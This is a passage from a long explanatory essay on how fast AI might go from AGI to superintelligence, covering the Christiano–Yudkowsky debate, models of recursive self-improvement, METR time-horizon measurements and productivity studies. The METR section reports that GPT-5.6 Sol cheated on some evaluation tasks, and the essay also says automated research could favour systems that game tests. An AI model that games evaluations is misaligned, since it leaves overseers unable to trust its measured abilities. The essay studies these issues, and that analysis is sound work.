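| AGI may be a by-product of other work | People will see it coming and invest heavily | It will be deliberate, but probably a research prototype |
| AGI needs one missing insight | This is rare in technology, and AI has depended little on single insights | Humans, atomic weapons and AlphaGo are examples |
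| AI crosses a threshold and can learn anything | Developers will cross it early, while the AI is still weak | A weak general system may not stay weak with 100 times the computing power |
| Understanding comes all at once | He was unsure what the argument was | Skills for simple tools turned out to work for spaceships |
| Powerful AI will spread much faster than weak AI | AI in between will spread at speeds in between | Laws and bureaucracy cause most of the delay |
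| AI will improve itself | AI that is mediocre at this will come first | Perhaps only a month or an hour earlier |
| A much larger training run will produce a leap | Somebody could have profited six months earlier from half the spending | Half the spending need not buy half the ability |
| Full automation removes the last human delay | By then people will be adding only a little | This is not how cars replaced horses |

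### Whether the slightly worse version matters

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse version of a technology nearly always exists first, but he disputes that it will have nearly as much effect. The Wright brothers built earlier machines, but those did not fly 80 percent slower than the famous one. A year before Bitcoin, no forerunner with most of the same ideas handled a tenth as many transactions.

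His clearest example is a nuclear reactor. If each neutron causes an average of 0.999 further neutrons, the reaction shrinks to about a 22,000th of its original size after 10,000 rounds. With an average of 1.001, which is 0.2% higher, it grows to about 22,000 times its original size. AI that improves AI might have a similar threshold, although the example can't show that it does.

Christiano replies that someone would have used a slower version first. If an AI could improve itself explosively in a day, an AI built years earlier should have been able to do so in a month. He expects AI to double the speed of AI research, then perhaps double it again in six months and again in three. Change would still become very fast, but people would see it coming. The reactor comparison is a weaker objection to his view than it first seems, because a reaction slightly above the threshold grows slowly if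 each round takes long enough. For AI, the speed would depend on how far the first AI to pass the threshold exceeds it and how long it takes to make the next one.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how crowded the field would be. Christiano attributed AlphaGo's sudden success to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the standard. He expected investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars, and thought that nobody would then find a giant improvement that everyone else had missed. Yudkowsky thought money often goes to the wrong place. The world spent huge amounts on transport before the first aeroplane and on weapons before the first atomic pile, but very little of it went to either invention. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's word "secrets" for valuable ideas that someone could discover but most people have missed, and said there are none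 left in the world Christiano describes.

Yudkowsky also rejected the economic test. He mainly expected growth of about 5 percent a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. He argued that regulation would keep even very good AI from affecting output much. For example, researchers can design a vaccine in a day, but approval takes far longer, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time. Christiano replied that some countries would let companies build factories, robots and solar panels, and that Yudkowsky should not claim credit for a theory that made no distinctive predictions before the end of the world.

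### How the forecasts have done since 2020

Christiano's predictions about coding assistants have held up best. In 2021 he called OpenAI's Codex "still not useful", but expected it to improve gradually and predicted that such tools would greatly speed up programming before anything dramatic happened. Five years later, agents translated all of Bun under one engineer's supervision. As he expected, AI was also helping with AI research before it could do all of that research. When Christiano forecast trillions in investment and probably trillions in revenue, Yudkowsky said it sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI computing. That is much of the way to Christiano's figure for investment, but revenue is still far below his forecast.

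Yudkowsky was right that impressive AI abilities might leave economic growth almost unchanged. AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and world output is nowhere near growing by 19 percent a year. If superintelligence arrived soon, the takeoff might well count as fast by Christiano's test, even though AI had improved in steps that people could follow. Christiano also expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks, but OpenAI's models passed through it in about two months on ARC-AGI-3.

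Christiano's expectations about competition have had mixed results. The leading AI companies are closely matched, as he would expect. He also thought AI developers would eventually move away from Nvidia's chips because such a profitable lead would attract rivals, but OpenAI still trained GPT-6 Astra on them.

On balance the period fits Christiano's views better, mostly because he said more about it. Yudkowsky told him in 2021 that a decade of useful AI without AGI would be only mildly surprising, so ordinary progress is only slight evidence against Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky's central prediction is about what happens once AI can improve itself without people, which no AI has yet fully done. The years since 2020 have made it less likely that AGI will come from an obscure prototype in a field where nobody else is investing. They are much weaker evidence about whether a well-funded industry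 will cross a threshold.

### Abrupt effects from smooth trends

Both men could be right if they are describing different measurements. Suppose an agent has to get 100 steps in a row right to finish a job alone. If it gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it finishes fewer than 1 job in 100. At 99 percent it finishes 37 in 100, and at 99.9 percent it finishes 90. A graph of its accuracy on single steps would look almost flat at the end, while its employer would see it go from almost always needing help to rarely needing it.

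People can soften this effect by doing the steps that the agent gets wrong. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives this as a reason to expect AI's usefulness to rise gradually, since an AI can be valuable without being good at every part of a job, whereas a wild animal has to be good enough at everything to survive. People can't soften the effect where they are too slow to help or nobody is checking the agent's work.

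Steady progress can also have sudden effects if rules delay its use. Christiano himself thinks a very fast takeoff is likely if people refuse for a long time to let AI speed up AI research and then change their minds, because the ability built up in the meantime would come into use all at once. A company that keeps its best models private creates a smaller version of the same problem. Its staff may see steady improvement every week, while everyone else sees nothing for months and then a sudden jump.

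## Mathematical models of how fast the first AGI would improve

Some researchers model the research process itself rather than look for historical parallels. They write equations for what goes into research and how hard the next improvement is to find, then calculate what happens once AI does the research.

Nick Bostrom gave the simplest version in *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

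Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people supply most of the effort, the rate of improvement depends mainly on how many people work on it. Once the AI supplies most of the effort, optimisation power rises with the AI's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear, and if it falls, growth is faster than exponential.

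The ratio is close to a definition, so it can't be used to make predictions without knowing how recalcitrance changes. Later modellers took an answer from the economics of innovation, where a standard finding is that ideas get harder to find as a field matures.

### A model of research feedback

Let *S* be software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI software gets out of a given quantity of computing power, and let *R* be research effort. The growth rate of *S* is

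*g* = *c* × *R*^*a* × *S*^(−*b*)

The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and *c* is a constant.

While people do the research, *g* stays steady only if research effort keeps growing. If effort grows at a rate *g*_R, it pushes *g* up at a rate of *a* × *g*_R, while the growing difficulty pushes it down at a rate of *b* × *g*. The two balance when

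*r* = *a*/*b* = *g*/*g*_R

The parameter *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can estimate it from past data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *S*. Putting this into the first equation, with a new constant *c*′, gives

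*g* = *c*′ × *S*^(*a* − *b*) = *c*′ × *S*^(*b*(*r* − 1))

If *r* is above 1, growth speeds up as software improves, and if *r* is below 1, it slows down. Each doubling of *S* takes *q* times as long as the one before, where

*q* = 2^(−*b*(*r* − 1))

If the first doubling takes a time *T*, ten doublings take

*T* × (1 + *q* + *q*² + … + *q*⁹) = *T* × (1 − *q*¹⁰) / (1 − *q*)

For example, suppose the first doubling takes six months, *b* is 0.5, and *r* is 1.2. Then *q* is 2^(−0.1), or about 0.933, and *q*¹⁰ is exactly 0.5. Ten doublings take 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.067 years, or about 3.7 years.

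| *r* | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11 months | 7.0 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5.0 years |
| 1.2 | 3.2 months | 3.7 years |
| 2 | 8 days | 1.7 years |

The value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up, and *b* affects how much. If *b* were 0.25 instead of 0.5, ten doublings at *r* = 1.2 would take 4.3 years.

An AI's intelligence does not rise in proportion to the efficiency of its software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By its figures, doubling the computing power used in training adds about 4.5 points. If doubling software efficiency has the same effect, a 1,024-fold gain (ten doublings) would add about 45 points, nearly three times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus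 4.8.

At *r* = 1.2, the equation also implies that infinitely many doublings would take only 7.5 years, ending at what mathematicians call a singularity. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects one in reality. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), he treats a singularity as a sign that the model must stop being accurate before that point.

### Davidson's model and Forethought's

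Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about Takeoff Speeds*, put much more of the process into one model. According to the summary in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson used the human brain to estimate the computing power needed to train an AGI. He divided AI software and hardware research into many tasks, and estimated how much additional effective compute developers would need to go from automating 20 percent of them to automating all of them. In the model, automation increased research effort, which improved software and so let the same chips provide more effective compute.

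With Davidson's own settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and the same model with newer data gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Its inputs affected the forecast at least as much as its equations did, and the comparison with the brain was a weak basis for one of the most important inputs.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published in 2025 by the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Davidson consider what would happen if AI could do all of AI research while the number of chips stayed the same. They conclude that feedback from better software could overcome diminishing returns, which in the model above means that *r* is greater than 1. According to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), their estimates of *r* range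 from 1 to 4.

An explosion with *r* above 1 could still be small or gradual, so Davidson and Houlden add two other quantities in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The first is how much research speeds up when AI takes it over. If research became five times as fast, *T* and every later doubling time would be a fifth as long. The second is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. If it reached them after three doublings, it would become only eight times as efficient, even with a high *r*.

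Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* considers three feedback loops in which AI could improve AI by writing better software, designing better chips, or helping to manufacture more chips. It puts the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These figures are judgements based on qualitative reasoning, not calculations.

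The loops also reinforce each other, so a loop too weak to cause an acceleration alone can still contribute to one. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also includes the extra income that AI generates, which pays for more research. In its simulation, automating all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. But companies can change software much faster than they can build chip factories, so the first months after AGI would depend mostly on the software loop, which Forethought considers the least certain.

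### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks a software explosion would come mainly from better judgement rather than more workers. Its 2025 model has three stages. First, AI automates all the coding at a leading company. Next, AI matches the best human researcher in research taste (skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results). Finally, AI does all the research, and progress either accelerates towards superintelligence or slows until more computing power is available.

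The emphasis on taste, or skill at choosing experiments, comes from a shortage of computing power to run them. When a company can write code almost instantly but can run only a limited number of tests, even faster coding achieves little, but choosing better tests still helps. Taste alone can sustain an acceleration only if AI's taste improves faster than good experiments become harder to find.

With the model's median settings, each doubling of research speed would take 20 percent longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. But successive doublings get faster in 38 percent of the simulations, and in 17 percent each takes no more than about 70 percent as long as the one before. With a first doubling of six months, ten doublings would take about 13 years if each took 20 percent longer than the last, and about 1.6 years if each took 30 percent less time.

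Progress in the full model is faster than these figures suggest, because the model also includes growing computing power and better coding. With Eli Lifland's settings, it gives a 26 percent chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43 percent chance in under three years. Lifland's own forecasts are higher, at 30 and 60 percent, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research and manufacturing.

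The developers acknowledge that many of the settings are intuitive guesses. To estimate how fast research taste will improve, they look at how fast AI has moved through the human range in other skills, although nobody knows whether taste will behave similarly. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the developers, trusts the model's takeoff forecasts less than its forecasts of dates. A model's structure can also matter a lot. The developers corrected earlier work that had not properly allowed for diminishing returns to software research, and a more careful treatment of automation made their median date for fully automated coding about two years later.

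### Two estimates close to the threshold

In most models, enough weak researchers can replace a good one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

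An explosion then requires AI both to become more efficient and to take on new tasks. If it only becomes more efficient, the tasks that only people can do limit progress. If it only takes on new tasks, the company has to spread the same computing power over more work. Each condition has its own version of *r*, and both values must be above 1.

Tadepalli estimates an *r* of 1.07 for efficiency by dividing its annual growth rate of 0.92 by a growth rate in research staff of 0.86. (These are logarithmic rates, equivalent to multiplying by about 2.5 and 2.4 each year.) The estimate for capability is 3.45. Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them, and efficiency was the weaker side in 80 percent. Tadepalli points out that the 49 percent depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not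 a forecast that an explosion is as likely as not.

Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself at present. They multiply three quantities: the return to research, the increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch index, and the increase in the index from better software. They estimate the first as 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, and the third as 6.5. (It is 6.5 rather than 4.5 because it is per unit of the natural logarithm instead of per doubling.) The product exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least

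1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 15 percent

They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 percent, based on a survey in which Anthropic staff said Claude made them four times as productive. The estimate spreads that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. They think the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated, which would make the true figure lower still. They also think it is rising.

The two papers are compatible. Tadepalli's conditions describe the eventual outcome if recent trends continue, and Cunningham and colleagues describe one stage before it. The loop could be too weak today, when people still do much of the research, and become strong enough as AI takes over that work.

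But the results depend heavily on how researchers measure the inputs. Tadepalli measures research effort by staff numbers. If effort has instead tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, Tadepalli's efficiency figure falls from 1.07 to 0.84, and the baseline forecast changes from an explosion to a slowdown.

### Routes from AGI to superintelligence

These equations mostly describe one route to superintelligence, recursive self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues also discuss three others: larger models with more data and computing power, fundamentally new methods, and large collectives of agents. Progress could follow all four at once. Their standard for superintelligence is that it should outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

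They also divide recursive improvement into three kinds. In the first, AI improves the designs of later systems, including their code and chips. In the second, it produces proofs, tools and notes that later systems learn from. In the third, a group of agents divides up its work better, then uses the time saved to grow and specialise further. The research-feedback equation fits the first kind best. It has no obvious way to represent a library of proofs that makes every later model better at mathematics.

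AI could improve a great deal even if current trends don't accelerate. Genewein and colleagues estimate, as noted earlier, that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Better algorithms contribute a factor of 3, enough to double effective compute about every seven and a half months, slightly slower than the six months in the worked example. If investment stopped growing, better hardware and software would still cut the cost of a fixed AI task each year to a quarter or less of what it was the year before. If it fell to exactly a quarter each year, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 after ten years.

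Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions that could slow or stop this growth. They regard the importance of each as an open question.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good human material | Simulations, practice and AI-generated data |
| Money and resources | Investment, chips or energy can't keep growing | Income from AI, and greater efficiency |
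| Neural networks | Large trained networks may not be enough | New methods, which AI might help to find |
| Harder research | Each improvement takes more effort | Better and cheaper AI researchers |
| Abstraction | AI trained on human concepts may not form new ones | Collectives of agents, or learning from raw experience |
| Evaluation | Nobody can test superhuman general ability quickly | AI-assisted testing, which remains unsolved |
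| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, public opposition or regulation | Economic and military competition |

The evaluation problem is especially serious for the equations because they assume that researchers can recognise an improvement. If AI researchers try millions of changes and keep whatever scores best on a test, they may end up with a system that does better on the test without being more capable. Cunningham and colleagues make the related point that AI could rapidly get better at a narrow task such as speeding up algorithms, where results are easy to check, while hardly improving at a broad one such as running a business. The feedback loop would still work, but few people outside the laboratory would call the result an intelligence explosion.

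### Tasks that AI cannot do

The best-known objection to fast takeoff is that a few unautomated tasks would hold up all the others. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which Gwern applied to tools that wait for people. If AI does 90 percent of the work instantly and people still do the rest, research can go at most ten times as fast.

This limit assumes that more of one task can never make up for less of another. In practice it often can, at least partly. A team with unlimited programmers could write elaborate simulations and so need less of a senior researcher's judgement. Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, σ. It is zero when no substitution is possible, and rises as substitution gets easier. When AI can do a share α of the tasks, and σ is below 1, Tadepalli shows that the largest possible speed-up is

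1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

With σ = 0, the strictest case, this gives the same tenfold limit. With σ = 0.5, the limit is 100, and with 0.61, Tadepalli's main estimate, it is about 370. Research would approach these limits only with an unlimited supply of AI labour.

The other reply is that the automated share of tasks would rise above 90 percent. At 99 percent, even the strictest version of the bottleneck argument allows a hundredfold speed-up. The pace of improvement therefore depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks, and Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

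Tadepalli uses the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, to estimate how fast the first AGI would improve. In this model, each time the horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60 percent of the research work that it could not do before. The model makes the strong assumption that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. This does not hold for jagged systems, whose abilities are uneven across tasks. For example, choosing which of two projects to fund might take a director ten minutes, but AI could still be bad at it long after learning to do a month of programming.

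The same limit can apply inside the software. If AI can improve only a process that uses half of a model's computing power, the whole model can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven progress to cause growth spurts, in which AI research speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve the slower part.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and similar work, and only about 10 percent on the final training of models. If there were a thousand times as many AI researchers, they would have to share the same chips.

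A small change to the model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that research effort depends on both AI labour and experiments, and that a 1 percent increase in labour raises effort by θ percent. If the number of experiments is fixed, *R* rises with *S*^θ instead of *S*, and progress speeds up only if

*r* × θ > 1

If labour and experiments matter equally, θ is 0.5 and *r* has to be above 2. Most published estimates are lower than that.

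Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. If each software improvement reduces the compute needed for experiments by the same proportion as the compute needed for AI labour, *R* rises in proportion to *S* again, and the condition goes back to *r* > 1. Lifland adds that companies with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to kinds of research that need fewer experiments.

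These replies are strongest if small experiments show what works in large models, but often they may not. In a study discussed by Tadepalli and by Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of model to find out where past efficiency gains came from. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Nearly all of it came from changes that help more as models get larger, while improvements that work equally well at any size contributed only a factor of about 2.6. If most improvements depend on greater scale, better software might achieve little once the supply of chips stopped growing.

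Another possible explanation is that developers found improvements for large models because those were the models they were building. With a fixed number of chips, they would have more reason to look for improvements that work at the size they had. The existing attempt to measure how well labour can replace experiments is by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, and Cunningham and colleagues call it inconclusive. Tadepalli leaves out experiments, so the 49 percent result does not account for this bottleneck.

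### The time each round takes

A further limit is that AI doesn't improve continuously. Developers have to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that it matters more for a singularity than the size of each improvement.

Ord's argument is simple. If a cycle can never take less than, say, a month, there are at most twelve cycles in a year. Each produces a finite improvement, so the total is finite too, no matter how large the improvements are. To reach a singularity, the cycles have to keep getting shorter, and quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. A toy model from 1985 by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, has this property. AI doubles the speed of computers in two years, which doubles the speed of the AI researchers, so the next doubling takes one year,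 the next six months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Real chip factories and training runs could not keep pace for long. Ord concludes that the default is an intelligence explosion without a singularity. But even if the time between generations stays fixed, growth can be far faster than exponential if each new system is good enough at research to bring a much larger improvement than the last.

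The generation time therefore limits the most extreme forecasts more than the moderate ones. In the worked example with *r* = 1.2, even the tenth doubling takes over three months, long enough for a training run of a month or two. With *r* = 2, the tenth doubling takes eight days. A developer whose training runs took two months could keep to that schedule only if a single run delivered several doublings.

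### Too many researchers at once

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a problem with inferring the strength of the feedback loop from past growth. In the usual model, if algorithm quality has grown faster than research effort, the same relationship will produce an explosion once AI does the research. But after ten doublings, that model has 1,024 times as many AI researchers working at the same time. Some research has to happen in order, because researchers need one result before they know what to try next, so a thousand of them can't do a thousand years of such work in one year.

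The model already allows for some crowding by setting *a* below 1. But the value of *a* comes from a period when research teams were much smaller, and it may fall as they grow. A modest fall would reverse the forecast. In the worked example, *r* = 1.2 corresponds to *a* = 0.6. If crowding lowered *a* to 0.4, *r* would be 0.8, and ten doublings would take seven years instead of 3.7.

Developers could avoid part of the problem by running each AI researcher faster instead of running more of them, a choice that managers of human researchers don't have. They could also make each one better. Neither would remove the problem completely, because chips can only run a single model so fast and experiments still take time.

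### The case against sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against sustained explosive growth. AI might speed up its own improvement for a while, but an intelligence explosion requires the acceleration to continue through many rounds of improvement. Ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks appear, and physical resources run out, and any one of these could end the acceleration early. Anyone who predicts an explosion therefore needs strong evidence that none of them will.

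Genewein and colleagues reply directly to the first point. Economists have found that keeping computer chips improving at the traditional rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many more people took decades, but if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about fifteen months. This is a good answer as far as thinking is concerned, but it does not cover the extra laboratories, chips or experiments that the larger workforce would need.

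Genewein and colleagues agree with Thorstad that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, and expect growth to level off eventually. Ord agrees, but thinks this might happen late. If software can improve a millionfold before reaching its limits, a model of explosive growth could be accurate for most of that range and wrong only at the end. Thorstad's argument is therefore strongest against growth without end, and weaker against a thousandfold improvement within a few years, which would be enough to transform the world.

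There is little evidence about how far software can improve. Cunningham and colleagues write that engineers can at most double the speed of code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, while other parts of AI have improved by many orders of magnitude and may continue to do so. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many doublings remain in total.

### The most important unknown

In Tadepalli's simulations, whether an explosion occurs depends far more on how fast AI is becoming more efficient at a fixed level of ability than on any other input. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five other inputs exactly would remove 24 percent. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fifth with the fastest gains.

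Estimates of how fast efficiency grows differ by a factor of more than ten. One estimate, based on the falling prices of running open-weight models, is that efficiency multiplies by 3.2 each year, with a 90 percent range from 1.5 to 6.8. Estimates based on training are about 2.7 for language models and 2.5 for image-recognition systems. If only improvements that work at any scale are counted, efficiency grows by about 9 percent a year. At Tadepalli's rate of growth in research effort, the highest of these central estimates gives an *r* of about 1.4 and the lowest about 0.1.

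Estimates of *r* are therefore uncertain too. Tadepalli compares that paper's own figure with those of Forethought; Ho and Whitfill; and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
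| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | Not given | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, which is some evidence for acceleration, but four of the six ranges include values well below 1. The figures also come from different periods and measure research effort in different ways. AI companies have much better data than outsiders, and Cunningham and colleagues would like them to publish how much computing power they use to train each model and how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

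Even with better data, researchers would still disagree about what to measure. Tadepalli's model treats an AI with better judgement than any human researcher as merely a more efficient worker, so it leaves out an explosion driven by research taste, which the AI Futures Project considers the most likely kind. If the project is right, the most important unknown is how quickly AI learns to choose good experiments, and there is even less evidence about that than about efficiency.

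## Measurements of how fast AI is improving

People who expect a fast takeoff and people who expect a slow one often cite the same graphs. The best-known graph is from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models. It shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete. Other researchers combine scores from many benchmarks, or try to measure how much AI already speeds up AI research.

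### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the average time (a geometric mean) of the people who succeed. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

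*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *P* is the chance that the agent succeeds, *t* is the time a person needs, and *k* controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the chance is 80 percent, which works out as *h* × (¼)^(1/*k*). If *k* is 1, a model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours has an 80 percent horizon of only 30 minutes.

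A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. The agent's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. The people METR timed were new to each project, so somebody who already knew the code would often need less time.

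*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes. In January, METR (2026) published a revision with more tasks, which put the doubling time for the whole period at 196 days, or about six and a half months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that MIT Technology Review gives a figure of four months. That figure is probably shorter because progress has been faster among recent models. Over a year, a horizon grows 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months and eightfold if it doubles every four.

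### Models that outgrow the test

By the spring of 2026, the best models could do nearly everything in METR's test. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The results were already very uncertain below that limit. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. At one doubling every seven months, going from the bottom of that range to the top would take more than two years. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy."

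OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it cheated on some tasks. METR estimated its horizon at about 11 hours when counting the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when excluding them, and more than 270 hours when counting them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. METR would have to pay for 3,200 hours of expert work to time two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks. The method also stops working at some point, because nobody can time people on a problem that no person has solved.

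It is also unclear whether each doubling is equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose almost in a straight line on the logarithmic scale. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could have made progress look unusually fast while models were passing through the easier range, but it can't explain a speed-up among models whose horizons were already over an hour.

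*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at judgement than at programming. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

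### Combining many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on many benchmarks, so it depends less on any one set of tasks. Epoch AI found that the best models gained about 8 points a year on the index before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. This is clear evidence that progress sped up, but a takeoff forecast also depends on whether progress is still accelerating.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress has sped up. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data set, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date, and checked how well each predicted later results. It found acceleration in three of four measures: the index, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), and a combined mathematics score. For these three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary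 language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

A pair of straight lines suggests that progress sped up once, when developers found a better way to train models, and then continued steadily at the new speed. If AI were already improving itself faster and faster, the second line should bend upwards. But several upward-bending curves fitted almost as well, so the data up to April can't rule out accelerating self-improvement.

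The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have recently trained models for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in the rate of improvement would be hard to detect.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic objection that nobody knows whether the step from 130 to 140 on an AI index is as big an improvement as the step from 140 to 150. One degree Celsius, by contrast, is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer. The shape of a graph of AI progress therefore depends partly on the scale. METR's horizon, for example, rises explosively when plotted in hours but in a fairly straight line when plotted in doublings. Lewis concludes that claims of exponential progress and claims that AI has stalled both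 need a scale that nobody has. That conclusion seems too strong when several measures built in different ways speed up or slow down at about the same time, but the objection is a good reason to distrust a forecast that depends on the exact shape of one curve.

### Programmers with and without AI

None of these graphs shows whether AI helps people do their work. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 open-source developers, who submitted tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers were 19 percent slower with AI, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*.

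The trial tested early-2025 AI tools with developers who already knew their code well, and the choice of tasks may have biased the result. One participant admits in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* to holding back important or daunting tasks rather than risk having to do them without AI. The developer also left out large, open-ended new projects, where AI might have helped more, and thought that later models needed much less guidance.

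By November 2025, METR was running a follow-up with about 40 developers (METR, 2025). Adding participants reduces random error, but it doesn't stop developers from withholding tasks they don't want to do without AI. This problem probably gets worse as AI improves, because developers become less willing to work without it on the tasks where it helps most.

Surveys are cheaper than trials but less reliable. Cunningham and colleagues' model of the feedback loop uses a fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's own staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks exactly what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey in May, objected to its small sample and wording, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about risk. Even so, METR (2026) considers surveys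 a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, because benchmarks cover a narrow range of tasks and trials are expensive.

### Why more code is not the same as more research

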